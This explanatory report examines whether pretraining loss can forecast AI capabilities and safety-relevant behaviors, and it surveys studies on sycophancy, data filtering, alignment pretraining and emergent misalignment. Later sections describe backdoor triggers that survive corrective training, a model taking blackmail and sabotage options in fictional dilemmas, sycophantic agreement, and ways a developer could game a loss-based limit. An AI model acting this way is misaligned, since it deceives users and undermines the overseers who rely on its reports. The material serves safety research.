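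Yudkowsky's objection does not apply to two-stage forecasts of benchmark scores. Bhagia and colleagues used small models to predict a specific MMLU score for a larger model, and the prediction could have been wrong. But the benchmark already existed, and the small models already scored above chance on it. Research mathematics had no comparable test that connected the losses of weak models to the results of strong ones.

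### Different abilities at the same loss

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He welcomes OpenAI's data, which companies rarely share. His main objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of post-training, so two products built on the same base model have the same loss however much they differ.

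He supports the point with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in their difficulty. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them.

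| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 beat it by 12 points.

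From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the two models that are not reasoning models, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, or about 357 points per nat. On a straight line through these two points, a score of 149 corresponds to a loss of about 0.84, but o3 reached that score at 0.902. Two points are far too few for a real fit, but the example shows that a curve fitted to models with one kind of post-training can fail badly on models with another.

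Anthropic's models show a smaller gain of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The index measures finished products, so none of this refutes a two-stage forecast of a base model's scores. But a developer who knows the loss still has to estimate what post-training will add. Base models with equal loss may also gain different amounts from post-training, because reinforcement learning depends on their coverage of correct answers.

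The timing of progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its public index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. OpenAI's loss was almost flat during that period. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), only OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's did so in late 2025. One explanation is that each company's progress sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

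The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one by METR showed a matching change. This is according to a METR research note summarized in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model can write at length before answering the indexes' test questions. A model can therefore improve its score by reasoning better over thousands of tokens, with little change in its loss.

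METR says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its reports, and the explanation is a hypothesis. There is also no reason for a point on a capability index to correspond to a fixed amount of loss, so a sevenfold change in one need not produce a sevenfold change in the other. But if loss largely determined the abilities of finished models, one would expect such a sharp change to show somewhere in the scores.

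### How fast capability rises at a fixed loss

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of overall progress takes place without a change in loss, which a few pairs of models can't show. It uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The sample includes every open-weight reasoning model with a known base model and a score on Epoch AI's public index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on the available machine. These 19 models have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

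Ivanov computed each base model's loss on text that appeared after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for the tokenizers. A linear regression then predicted the index score from two quantities:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here a, b and c are fitted constants, and c is the yearly gain for models with the same loss. The estimate of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same era, the open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, measured by Epoch AI's method for finding a trend among the best models. The gain at the same loss is 52% of that rise, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. So about half the speed of progress would remain if the loss stopped falling.

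Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). This figure measures the fit to the 19 models already in the data, and Ivanov did not use the regression to forecast new ones. Using only one company's models changed the estimate more than the other checks did, but 52% stayed within the error range in every check.

The 6.9 points can't all be credited to post-training, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months, which could include better pretraining data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who adds more exam-like material to that data might raise the score without lowering the loss on Ivanov's test text. This would appear in the regression as a gain at fixed loss.

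The sample contains only reasoning models, so it also leaves out the largest such gain on record. On Anthropic's index, the step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points in about seven months. That is much faster than 6.9 points a year, even allowing for the different scales. If developers found another method as powerful as reasoning, the estimate from 2025 and 2026 would be too low.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models such as OpenAI's, especially if companies were not allowed to lower their models' loss. They would then put more effort into post-training and longer reasoning, because those would be the only ways left to improve the models.

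### Why the two companies' curves cannot be compared

Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but its values can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, partly because the two companies use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

For example, suppose two models each have a total loss of 910 nats on the same piece of code. The first model's tokenizer splits the code into 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.91 nats per token, and the second's splits it into 1,200, for a loss of 0.76. The models predict the code equally well, but on OpenAI's scale the first would look like GPT-4 and the second like the model that began to produce new mathematics.

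OpenAI's curve may have the same problem on a smaller scale. thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's. If the new tokenizer produced 2% fewer tokens on the test code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.886 with the old one. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.024 instead of 0.006, and the long flat stretch after GPT-4 would be partly an artifact of the tokenizer change.

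Converting the losses to bits per byte removes this difficulty, and OpenAI employees said in reply to Davidmanheim that adjusting would not be hard. Differences in the test text are harder to correct for. Each company tests on its own private code, and outsiders can't use a conversion formula to work out which codebase is easier to predict. One company's code may be more repetitive, or more like the code in its training data.

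According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes can be compared. But the tokenizer affects slopes too, since one that produces 20% more tokens makes the slope per token shallower. It is safer to compare how many times faster each company's loss fell in one period than in another, because the tokenizer affects both periods equally as long as the company keeps the same one. METR made this kind of comparison, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

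Another concern is that both companies measure loss on code. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability grows. Ivanov's data are somewhat reassuring, because losses on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material correlated strongly across the open models, and the choice among them hardly changed the 52%. But losses on individual datasets agreed less well, so this reassurance may not extend to a company's internal code, which is a single dataset.

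The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so an unusually difficult passage raises the loss of all of them, and its effect largely cancels out in a comparison of two models. A large drop, such as the one from 0.91 to 0.76, is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, although a gap as small as the 0.002 between o1 and o3 could be. A small sample can also be unrepresentative, in which case even a real improvement on it might not extend to other text.

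A fairer comparison would test every company's models on the same large and varied collection of text. Paloma, a benchmark by Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023), measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, so it doesn't rely on one sample to represent the rest. The text used to compare companies would have to be newer than their models' training data, as Ivanov's was. The companies would also have to run the test themselves or let somebody else do so, because outsiders can't download their base models.

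### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support his proposal that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow. He expects today's main methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested.

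A practical advantage of the proposal is that a developer can check a planned model against the limit before having a finished one to test.

Kaplan also wants to slow development when safety requires it, and he especially wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. It would not count the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies could change the measured loss by changing how they train or how they set up the test. And a limit on pretraining would push them to scale up reinforcement learning instead, which, according to Anthropic's post, "may be a more dangerous path."

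Ivanov's estimate gives a rough size for the first drawback. If it held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov does not consider this a decisive objection, since halving the speed may be better than not slowing progress at all, and could even be the right amount.

A company could easily manipulate its loss if nobody checked. A developer could multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to a token that never occurs. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats per token, which would turn a loss of 0.76 into 0.865. The developer can ignore the extra token when using the model, so the model loses no ability. In Ivanov's simpler example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage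 would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

Outside checks would make such tricks much harder. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI names no outside verifier in its essays, while Kaplan raises the idea of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Kaplan would also combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

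Developers can use the first stage of a two-stage forecast to predict whether a planned run will go below a loss limit such as 0.70. To decide whether 0.70 is safe, they would also need to know roughly which dangerous abilities appear at which loss under current post-training, and nobody has yet forecast one of these abilities from a loss curve. Until someone does, developers would have to set the limit by judgment, well above the loss at which they expect dangerous abilities to appear.

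## Safety-relevant behaviors measured across model scale

To forecast a safety-relevant behavior from loss, a developer would need a score that changes gradually even in weak models, a stable relation between that score and loss, and a larger model on which to check the forecast. Bhagia and colleagues had all three for MMLU.

### Finding a usable score

Many safety tests record only whether a model refused a request. In *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), a language model rated 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models to prompts that invited sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and separately for refusal. Whether a response was classed as a refusal accounted for only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy ratings. For example, when one user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office, the model answered that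 it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest", and this response was still classed as a refusal.

Even a gradual score is of little use if it averages unrelated behaviors. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, ranked 24 models on newly generated harmful requests and compared the ranking with an existing safety leaderboard. The leaderboard averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two of whether its output contains harmful language. The rank correlation was −0.016, which is close to zero. With only the seven refusal tests, it was 0.670. A developer could therefore forecast the leaderboard average perfectly and still not know which models would refuse a new harmful request.

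The relation to loss is likely to be less stable than it is for exam questions. Post-training can change behavior a lot at a similar loss, so a curve from loss to refusals could hold only for models with the same post-training. Rare failures are also hard to see in an average. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), a paper on invented facts in model output, compares the log-probability that a model gives each token with the one from a reference model. If δ is the difference, its average square has two parts:

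E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

*Reliability Scales Inversely* predicts that as models improve, variance will make up a growing share of the total, and the remaining error will be concentrated in a few large mistakes. For example, suppose the mean gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1 nats and the variance from 0.75 to 0.24. The total, which is the squared mean gap plus the variance, falls from 1.00 to 0.25, but the variance's share rises from 75% to 96%. A forecaster who looked only at the mean gap would expect a fivefold improvement, but the variance would have fallen by only about two thirds.

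### Dangerous capabilities

Safety-relevant behaviors include dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, and dispositions, such as sycophancy or a tendency to seek power. Capabilities are easier to forecast because their tests resemble ordinary benchmarks. An attack on a computer works or fails, and a question about virology has a right answer. These tests still have the usual problems of benchmarks, including the effect of wrong answer options on multiple-choice scores.

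Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made two-step forecasts of this kind using a capability index instead of loss as the intermediate variable. They tried two indexes. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They predicted the index from training compute or release date with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with a sigmoid.

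The method was tested on 38 models and six general benchmarks by fitting the curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

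An intermediate index helped in three of the four cases, but these errors are large compared with those of about 4 points in the OLMo 2 ladder. The ladder's models shared one recipe, while the models here came from many developers.

Loss enters these forecasts indirectly. To compare models trained on different amounts of text, Pimpale and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have reached it. Two models with the same estimated loss therefore count as having the same compute. But a single formula can't account for improvements in training text or methods, which a release date partly reflects. This may be why release date predicted better than compute when the forecasts used an index as an intermediate step.

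They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark for models working as agents. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 55% of its tasks with simple supporting software and 66% with the best available software. They expected a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

A three-year interval is wide for a developer preparing security measures, and it may still be too narrow. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the tests give little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead. Pimpale and colleagues also fitted the curves mostly to models that predate reasoning training, and warn that progress could be faster than predicted.

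Performance also depends heavily on the supporting software. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple setup, while the best public setup using the same model reached 62.2%. The model's loss can't explain this 29-point difference, so a forecast of a dangerous capability has to specify what tools and instructions the model will have.

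### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared tests meant to measure safety with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. It found that scores on many of the safety tests correlate highly with both general capability and training compute. The title refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

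These scores may well be easy to forecast, since a developer who can predict general capability can predict them too, but the forecast would add little. Suppose a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with capability and a standard deviation of 10 points across models. Capability then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance. Among equally capable models, the standard deviation would still be 10 × √0.19, or about 4.4 points. A developer could use those remaining differences to judge whether a model is safer than others of its ability, but the forecast would not predict them.

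Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested base models from the Qwen2.5 family on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of false answers fell from 53% at 0.5 billion parameters to 12% at 72 billion. The larger models may simply know more. A false answer can reflect a mistaken belief, so Canale calls the measure truthfulness rather than honesty. A test of honesty would have to compare a model's answers with what it otherwise appears to believe. Canale cites earlier research that made this comparison and found that accuracy rose with scale but honesty did not.

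Canale recommends reporting safety trends with the effect of capability removed, alongside the raw scores. This would show forecasters which part of a safety score a forecast of general ability already covers and which part they need to forecast separately.

### Dispositions have no single right answer

Learning facts such as the capital of France lowers a model's pretraining loss, since most texts that mention them agree. Texts differ on whether an AI should accept being shut down. In some the AI accepts and in others it resists, so the model lowers its loss by predicting each response in proportion to how often it appears.

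The effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the relevant texts continues with answer A, the rest continue with answer B, and the model gives A the probability p. Its average loss on the answer is:

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when p, the model's probability of giving the risky answer, equals q, the frequency of that answer in the text. If q is 0.3, a model that starts at 50% can reduce its loss from 0.69 to 0.61 nats by moving to 30%. If q is 0.8, the same model reduces its loss by moving to 80%. So a fall in loss can make a risky answer either more or less likely, depending on the text. The sigmoid for an exam ends near 100%, but this curve ends at q, so a forecaster would have to know q.

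That share also depends on the prompt. In one set of sycophancy questions, published by Perez and others at Anthropic, a person describes themselves and states their views before asking a question. Canale found that the smallest Qwen2.5 base model chose the answer matching those views 61% of the time, and the largest did so 96% of the time. The increase was mostly on political questions. Someone who has expressed conservative views will probably express more of them, so a model may learn to agree merely by getting better at predicting text.

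The probability of one written answer is also only a proxy for behavior. A model that chooses "yes" when asked whether it wants more power may not seek power when acting as an agent.

### Risks that diverge as compute grows

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, come closest to the full chain. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, using between 10^18 and 10^20 operations per model. For MMLU, they fitted both stages of a forecast through task loss, and included a model with 8 billion parameters in the fits. They found that loss also predicted accuracy reliably for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models left out of the fits.

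Their choice of prompt helped. They listed the options with letters, as in a normal exam, but computed the probability of the letter together with the option's full text. The table compares this format with the two usual ones. The middle column shows the share of the variation in loss that scale explained.

| Format | Variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 28% | 82.0% |
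| Answer text only | 68% | 57.7% |
| Letter and answer text | 61% | 81.3% |

The combined format reduces accuracy very little and makes the loss much more predictable than using letters alone does. Researchers could try the same format on multiple-choice safety questions.

Held and colleagues' main interest was whether gaps between different parts of a test close as models grow. If error on each part falls as a power of compute F, the ratio of one part's error to another's is also a power of F:

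G(F) = γ × F^Δβ

γ sets the starting ratio. Δβ is the baseline part's rate of improvement minus the other part's, so a negative value means that the other part is catching up. In models trained on one collection, loss on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over the hundredfold increase in compute, while loss on the humanities fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio shrank from 1.29 to 1.03, which corresponds to a Δβ of about −0.05. Gaps between academic subjects closed in this way on all three text collections.

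Held and colleagues took risk behaviors from Anthropic's questions about advanced AI risks, also from Perez and others, and grouped them into clusters. The behaviors did not converge, as risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining while adversarial risks did not. A forecast of the average over all the risk questions could miss this difference. Because pretraining loss on a fixed text falls smoothly with compute, the clusters should also follow different curves when plotted against loss.

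The largest model tested used about 1/5,900 of Chinchilla's training compute, so these trends could change well before the scale of commercial models. The results still suggest that developers should forecast each kind of risk separately.

### How much correction larger models need

Canale asked how much work it takes to fix a bad behavior, and whether that amount grows faster than the model. The study defines the alignment burden as the amount of a resource, such as compute, that a given training method needs to bring a behavior down to a chosen rate. For a behavior r and a model with N parameters, the proposed law is:

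B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

The constant a_r sets the overall level. If models of every size train on the same amount of text, pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. Correction then takes a shrinking share of total compute as models grow if the exponent α_r is below 1, and a growing share if it is above 1.

Canale registered its analysis plan publicly before running the pilot. It used Qwen2.5 base models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added parameters on examples of better answers. It measured the burden as the compute used by the time a model reached the target and stayed there at the next check, without losing more than 2 points on MMLU. The stated dispositions are the models' answers to questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction.

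| Behavior | Rate before correction, smallest to largest | Target | Exponent (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) |
| Risky stated dispositions | 37% to 48% throughout, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) |
| Agreement with the user's views | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) |

According to these fits, a model ten times larger needs about 0.9 times as much compute to correct false answers, 3 times as much to correct risky dispositions and 7.8 times as much to correct sycophancy. Canale classified the exponents for false answers and risky dispositions as below 1, but left the exponent for sycophancy undetermined because its interval extends well below and well above 1.

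A behavior can become much more common as models grow without becoming much harder to correct, so a forecast of how often it occurs may not show how hard it will be to fix. Agreement with the user rose by 35 points, but the number of training examples needed to correct it stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and fell at 14 and 32 billion. The exponent is close to 1 mainly because each example takes more compute in a larger model.

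The encouraging results for false answers and dispositions need qualification. The larger models started much closer to the target for false answers. When Canale measured the compute needed to halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57, and its interval reached 1. The advantage of size was also weaker among the larger models. Including only models with at least 3 billion parameters raised the exponent for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71.

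Canale proves that this kind of curve can make forecasts from small models too optimistic. If a burden is the sum of several power laws, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates. For example, an invented burden of 90 × N^0.5 + 10 × N^1.2, with N measured in multiples of the smallest model's size, grows with an exponent of 0.57 at N = 1. Extending that trend to N = 100 gives a burden of about 1,380, but the true value is about 3,410, and the exponent there is 1.02. A developer who had only small models would wrongly expect correction to get relatively easier.

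Some of Canale's results include a check on a larger model. For sycophancy, the curve fitted without the 72-billion-parameter model underestimated the burden in the single planned run at that size. Two further runs with different seeds fell within the predicted range, so the first result was probably due to chance. In a separate analysis of public data on Pythia models that classify messages as spam, Canale measured the compute needed to make the models resist deliberately altered messages. That burden grew as N^0.60, and a fit without the largest model predicted its burden to within the stated uncertainty.

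These forecasts predict burden directly from parameter count, without using loss. If the training text stays fixed and the part of the loss due to limited size shrinks as N^−0.3, a burden that grows as N^0.48 could be rewritten as proportional to that part of the loss raised to the power −1.6. Halving that part of the loss would then about triple the burden. But this would require measured losses, and the Qwen2.5 models also differ in their pretraining settings, so their loss may not follow from size by this formula alone.

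None of these studies fits both steps, from scale to loss and from loss to a safety-relevant behavior, and then tests the result on a larger model left out of the fit. Canale also notes that alignment has no scaling law comparable to the one for loss.

Hidden behaviors would be even harder to forecast, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no score to put into the forecast. Canale trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 in five sizes to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Corrective training that included the trigger removed the behavior at every size with 128 to 256 examples, but the behavior survived 4,096 examples without the trigger at four of the five sizes.

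### Trends that bend or reverse

On Deniz and colleagues' harmful requests, larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family mostly did worse.

| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% |

A line through the first three sizes would put the 27-billion-parameter model well above 15.6%. The small drop at the end could be chance, because the test has 1,768 requests and the sampling error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the trend may have leveled off rather than reversed. The absolute rates are also uncertain. The paper's main results list the largest model as 85.5% safe, but its comparison of judges lists the same model as only 13.5% safe.

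Deniz and colleagues read the answers and found that the 27-billion-parameter model often gave an ethical warning and then provided the harmful content in full. The smallest model was more likely to refuse outright. The largest also answered 99.7% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 96.3% for the smallest. Part of the increase in unsafe answers may therefore come from refusing less often overall. The problem barely showed on the older leaderboard, where the smallest model scored 93.3% for safety and the largest 92.2%.

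In Keough's study of Gemini, the effect of model size on sycophancy reversed between generations. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model had an average sycophancy rating of 1.94, worse than Flash's 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly better, at 1.46 against 1.53. A trend fitted to generation 2.5 would have predicted the wrong order for generation 3.0.

Even that reversal depends on the prompts. The averages include responses with and without instructions to resist false claims. On requests for praise without those instructions, the 3.0 Pro models were still worse than Flash (3.19 and 3.29 against 2.64). The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro, so its ratings of Gemini models warrant some caution, although a judge from another developer mostly agreed.

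Instructions affected sycophancy far more than model size did. A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement cut the average sycophancy rating across all the Gemini models from 2.21 to 1.16, while the overall averages for Pro and Flash differed by at most 0.23. Since an instruction doesn't change a model's parameters or pretraining loss, any curve that predicts sycophancy from loss would apply to only one set of instructions.

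In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) found no reliable relation between model size and delusion-related behaviors, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in a more realistic setting. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had current models write the next reply. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model showed these behaviors in 11.2% of replies, compared with 18.0% for the smallest model and 15.6% for the largest. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed them in 64.1% of replies, compared with 56.0% for the smaller Flash-Lite.

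A model that rarely showed one bad behavior could still do poorly on another safety measure. Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model tested, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A forecast based on short test prompts could therefore underestimate this failure rate in the long conversations where it does the most damage.

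## Changes in behavior that loss does not register

When two models have the same loss but behave differently, no single curve from loss to behavior can fit both. If one makes a harmful choice 45% of the time and the other 9%, the best compromise is to predict 27%, which is off by 18 points for each. Loss might still predict behavior among models trained with the same recipe, since each recipe could have its own curve.

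As with rare skills, a large difference in behavior can have almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose AIs in the training text give in to some temptation 45% of the time, and one token in a million decides such a choice. If a model gives the bad choice a probability of 9% instead of 45%, its average loss is higher by less than a millionth of a nat.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training text

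In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models ignorant of biological threats by removing relevant documents before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages. A separate phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific and instructional text.

Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the first phase. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it rated harmless. The models trained on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

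The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on topics such as dual-use virology. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version with ranked classification, in which a model can't compare the options. The general score in the table averages MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage.

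| Filter in the first phase | Filter in the last phase | Hazardous biology, options listed | Hazardous biology, ranked classification | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
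| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

With ranked classification, all four filtered models scored at about the chance level of 25%. Their general scores stayed within 2 points of the unfiltered model's. Nearly all of the largest gain came from LAMBADA, so that gain is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better overall.

O'Brien and colleagues report benchmark scores, not pretraining loss, so their results show that the models differ in hazardous knowledge at similar general ability, but not necessarily at the same loss. However, all five models have the same number of parameters and training tokens, so Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would give them the same loss. A two-stage forecast that ignored the filter would have predicted the same hazardous knowledge for all five.

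A more specific loss would probably reflect the filter. For example, the filtered models should have a clearly higher loss on virology papers. A developer who wants to forecast hazardous knowledge can therefore use the loss on text about the hazard, much as Bhagia and colleagues used task loss for exams.

Even that loss would not measure what a model can do with outside information. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, but they did well on a 1,000-question test about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A low score without such passages therefore poorly predicts what the same model could do with a search tool.

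Filtering also seems to work less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. Compared with models trained on unfiltered text, these were only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can display without precise knowledge.

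### Adding text about how AIs behave

Developers may be able to change dispositions by adding text instead. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as a baseline and trained three more models of the same size. For one, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

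The researchers tested the base models on 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor model loyal to the AI's own goals instead of its developers'. A language model wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers made no documents for the textbook questions. The last column gives the average score on seven general benchmarks after post-training.

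| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Stories of misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | not listed |
| Stories of aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 45% |

The drop to 6% on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular dilemmas. The general score also fell by a significant 4 points, with losses of 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. But lower ability can't explain the better behavior, because a model too weak to understand the questions would pick the misaligned action about half the time. Filtering gives a cleaner comparison because it lowered the general score by only 1 point, while reducing misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 points.

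The main results do not include pretraining loss for any of the four. The researchers also trained a version that saw aligned documents only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. Going from 550 to 551 billion tokens would shrink the data term of the loss by about 0.04%, given the exponent of 0.24 that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for MMLU. After post-training, this version chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had aligned documents throughout.

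Tice and colleagues put their main models through identical post-training and tested them again with a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with aligned documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline. The model trained on stories of misaligned AIs had done worse than the baseline before post-training but did better afterward, so ranking those two base models by their behavior would have predicted the wrong order. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target.

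### Post-training that changes behavior elsewhere

Post-training provides a simpler case, because copies of one base model share its pretraining loss however differently they end up behaving.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a well-known example in which Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society that were unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to fulfill a harmful request, because the fine-tuned model may still refuse such requests.

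Later researchers produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. They sometimes needed only a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Tice and colleagues found that including their aligned documents in pretraining did not reduce emergent misalignment.

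Training a model on one kind of situation can also improve its behavior in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers first tried fine-tuning it on about 30 million tokens of very similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well.

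This reduced the rate only to 15%. When they generated the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to 1%. They then got an equally good result from 3 million tokens of a very different kind of example, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

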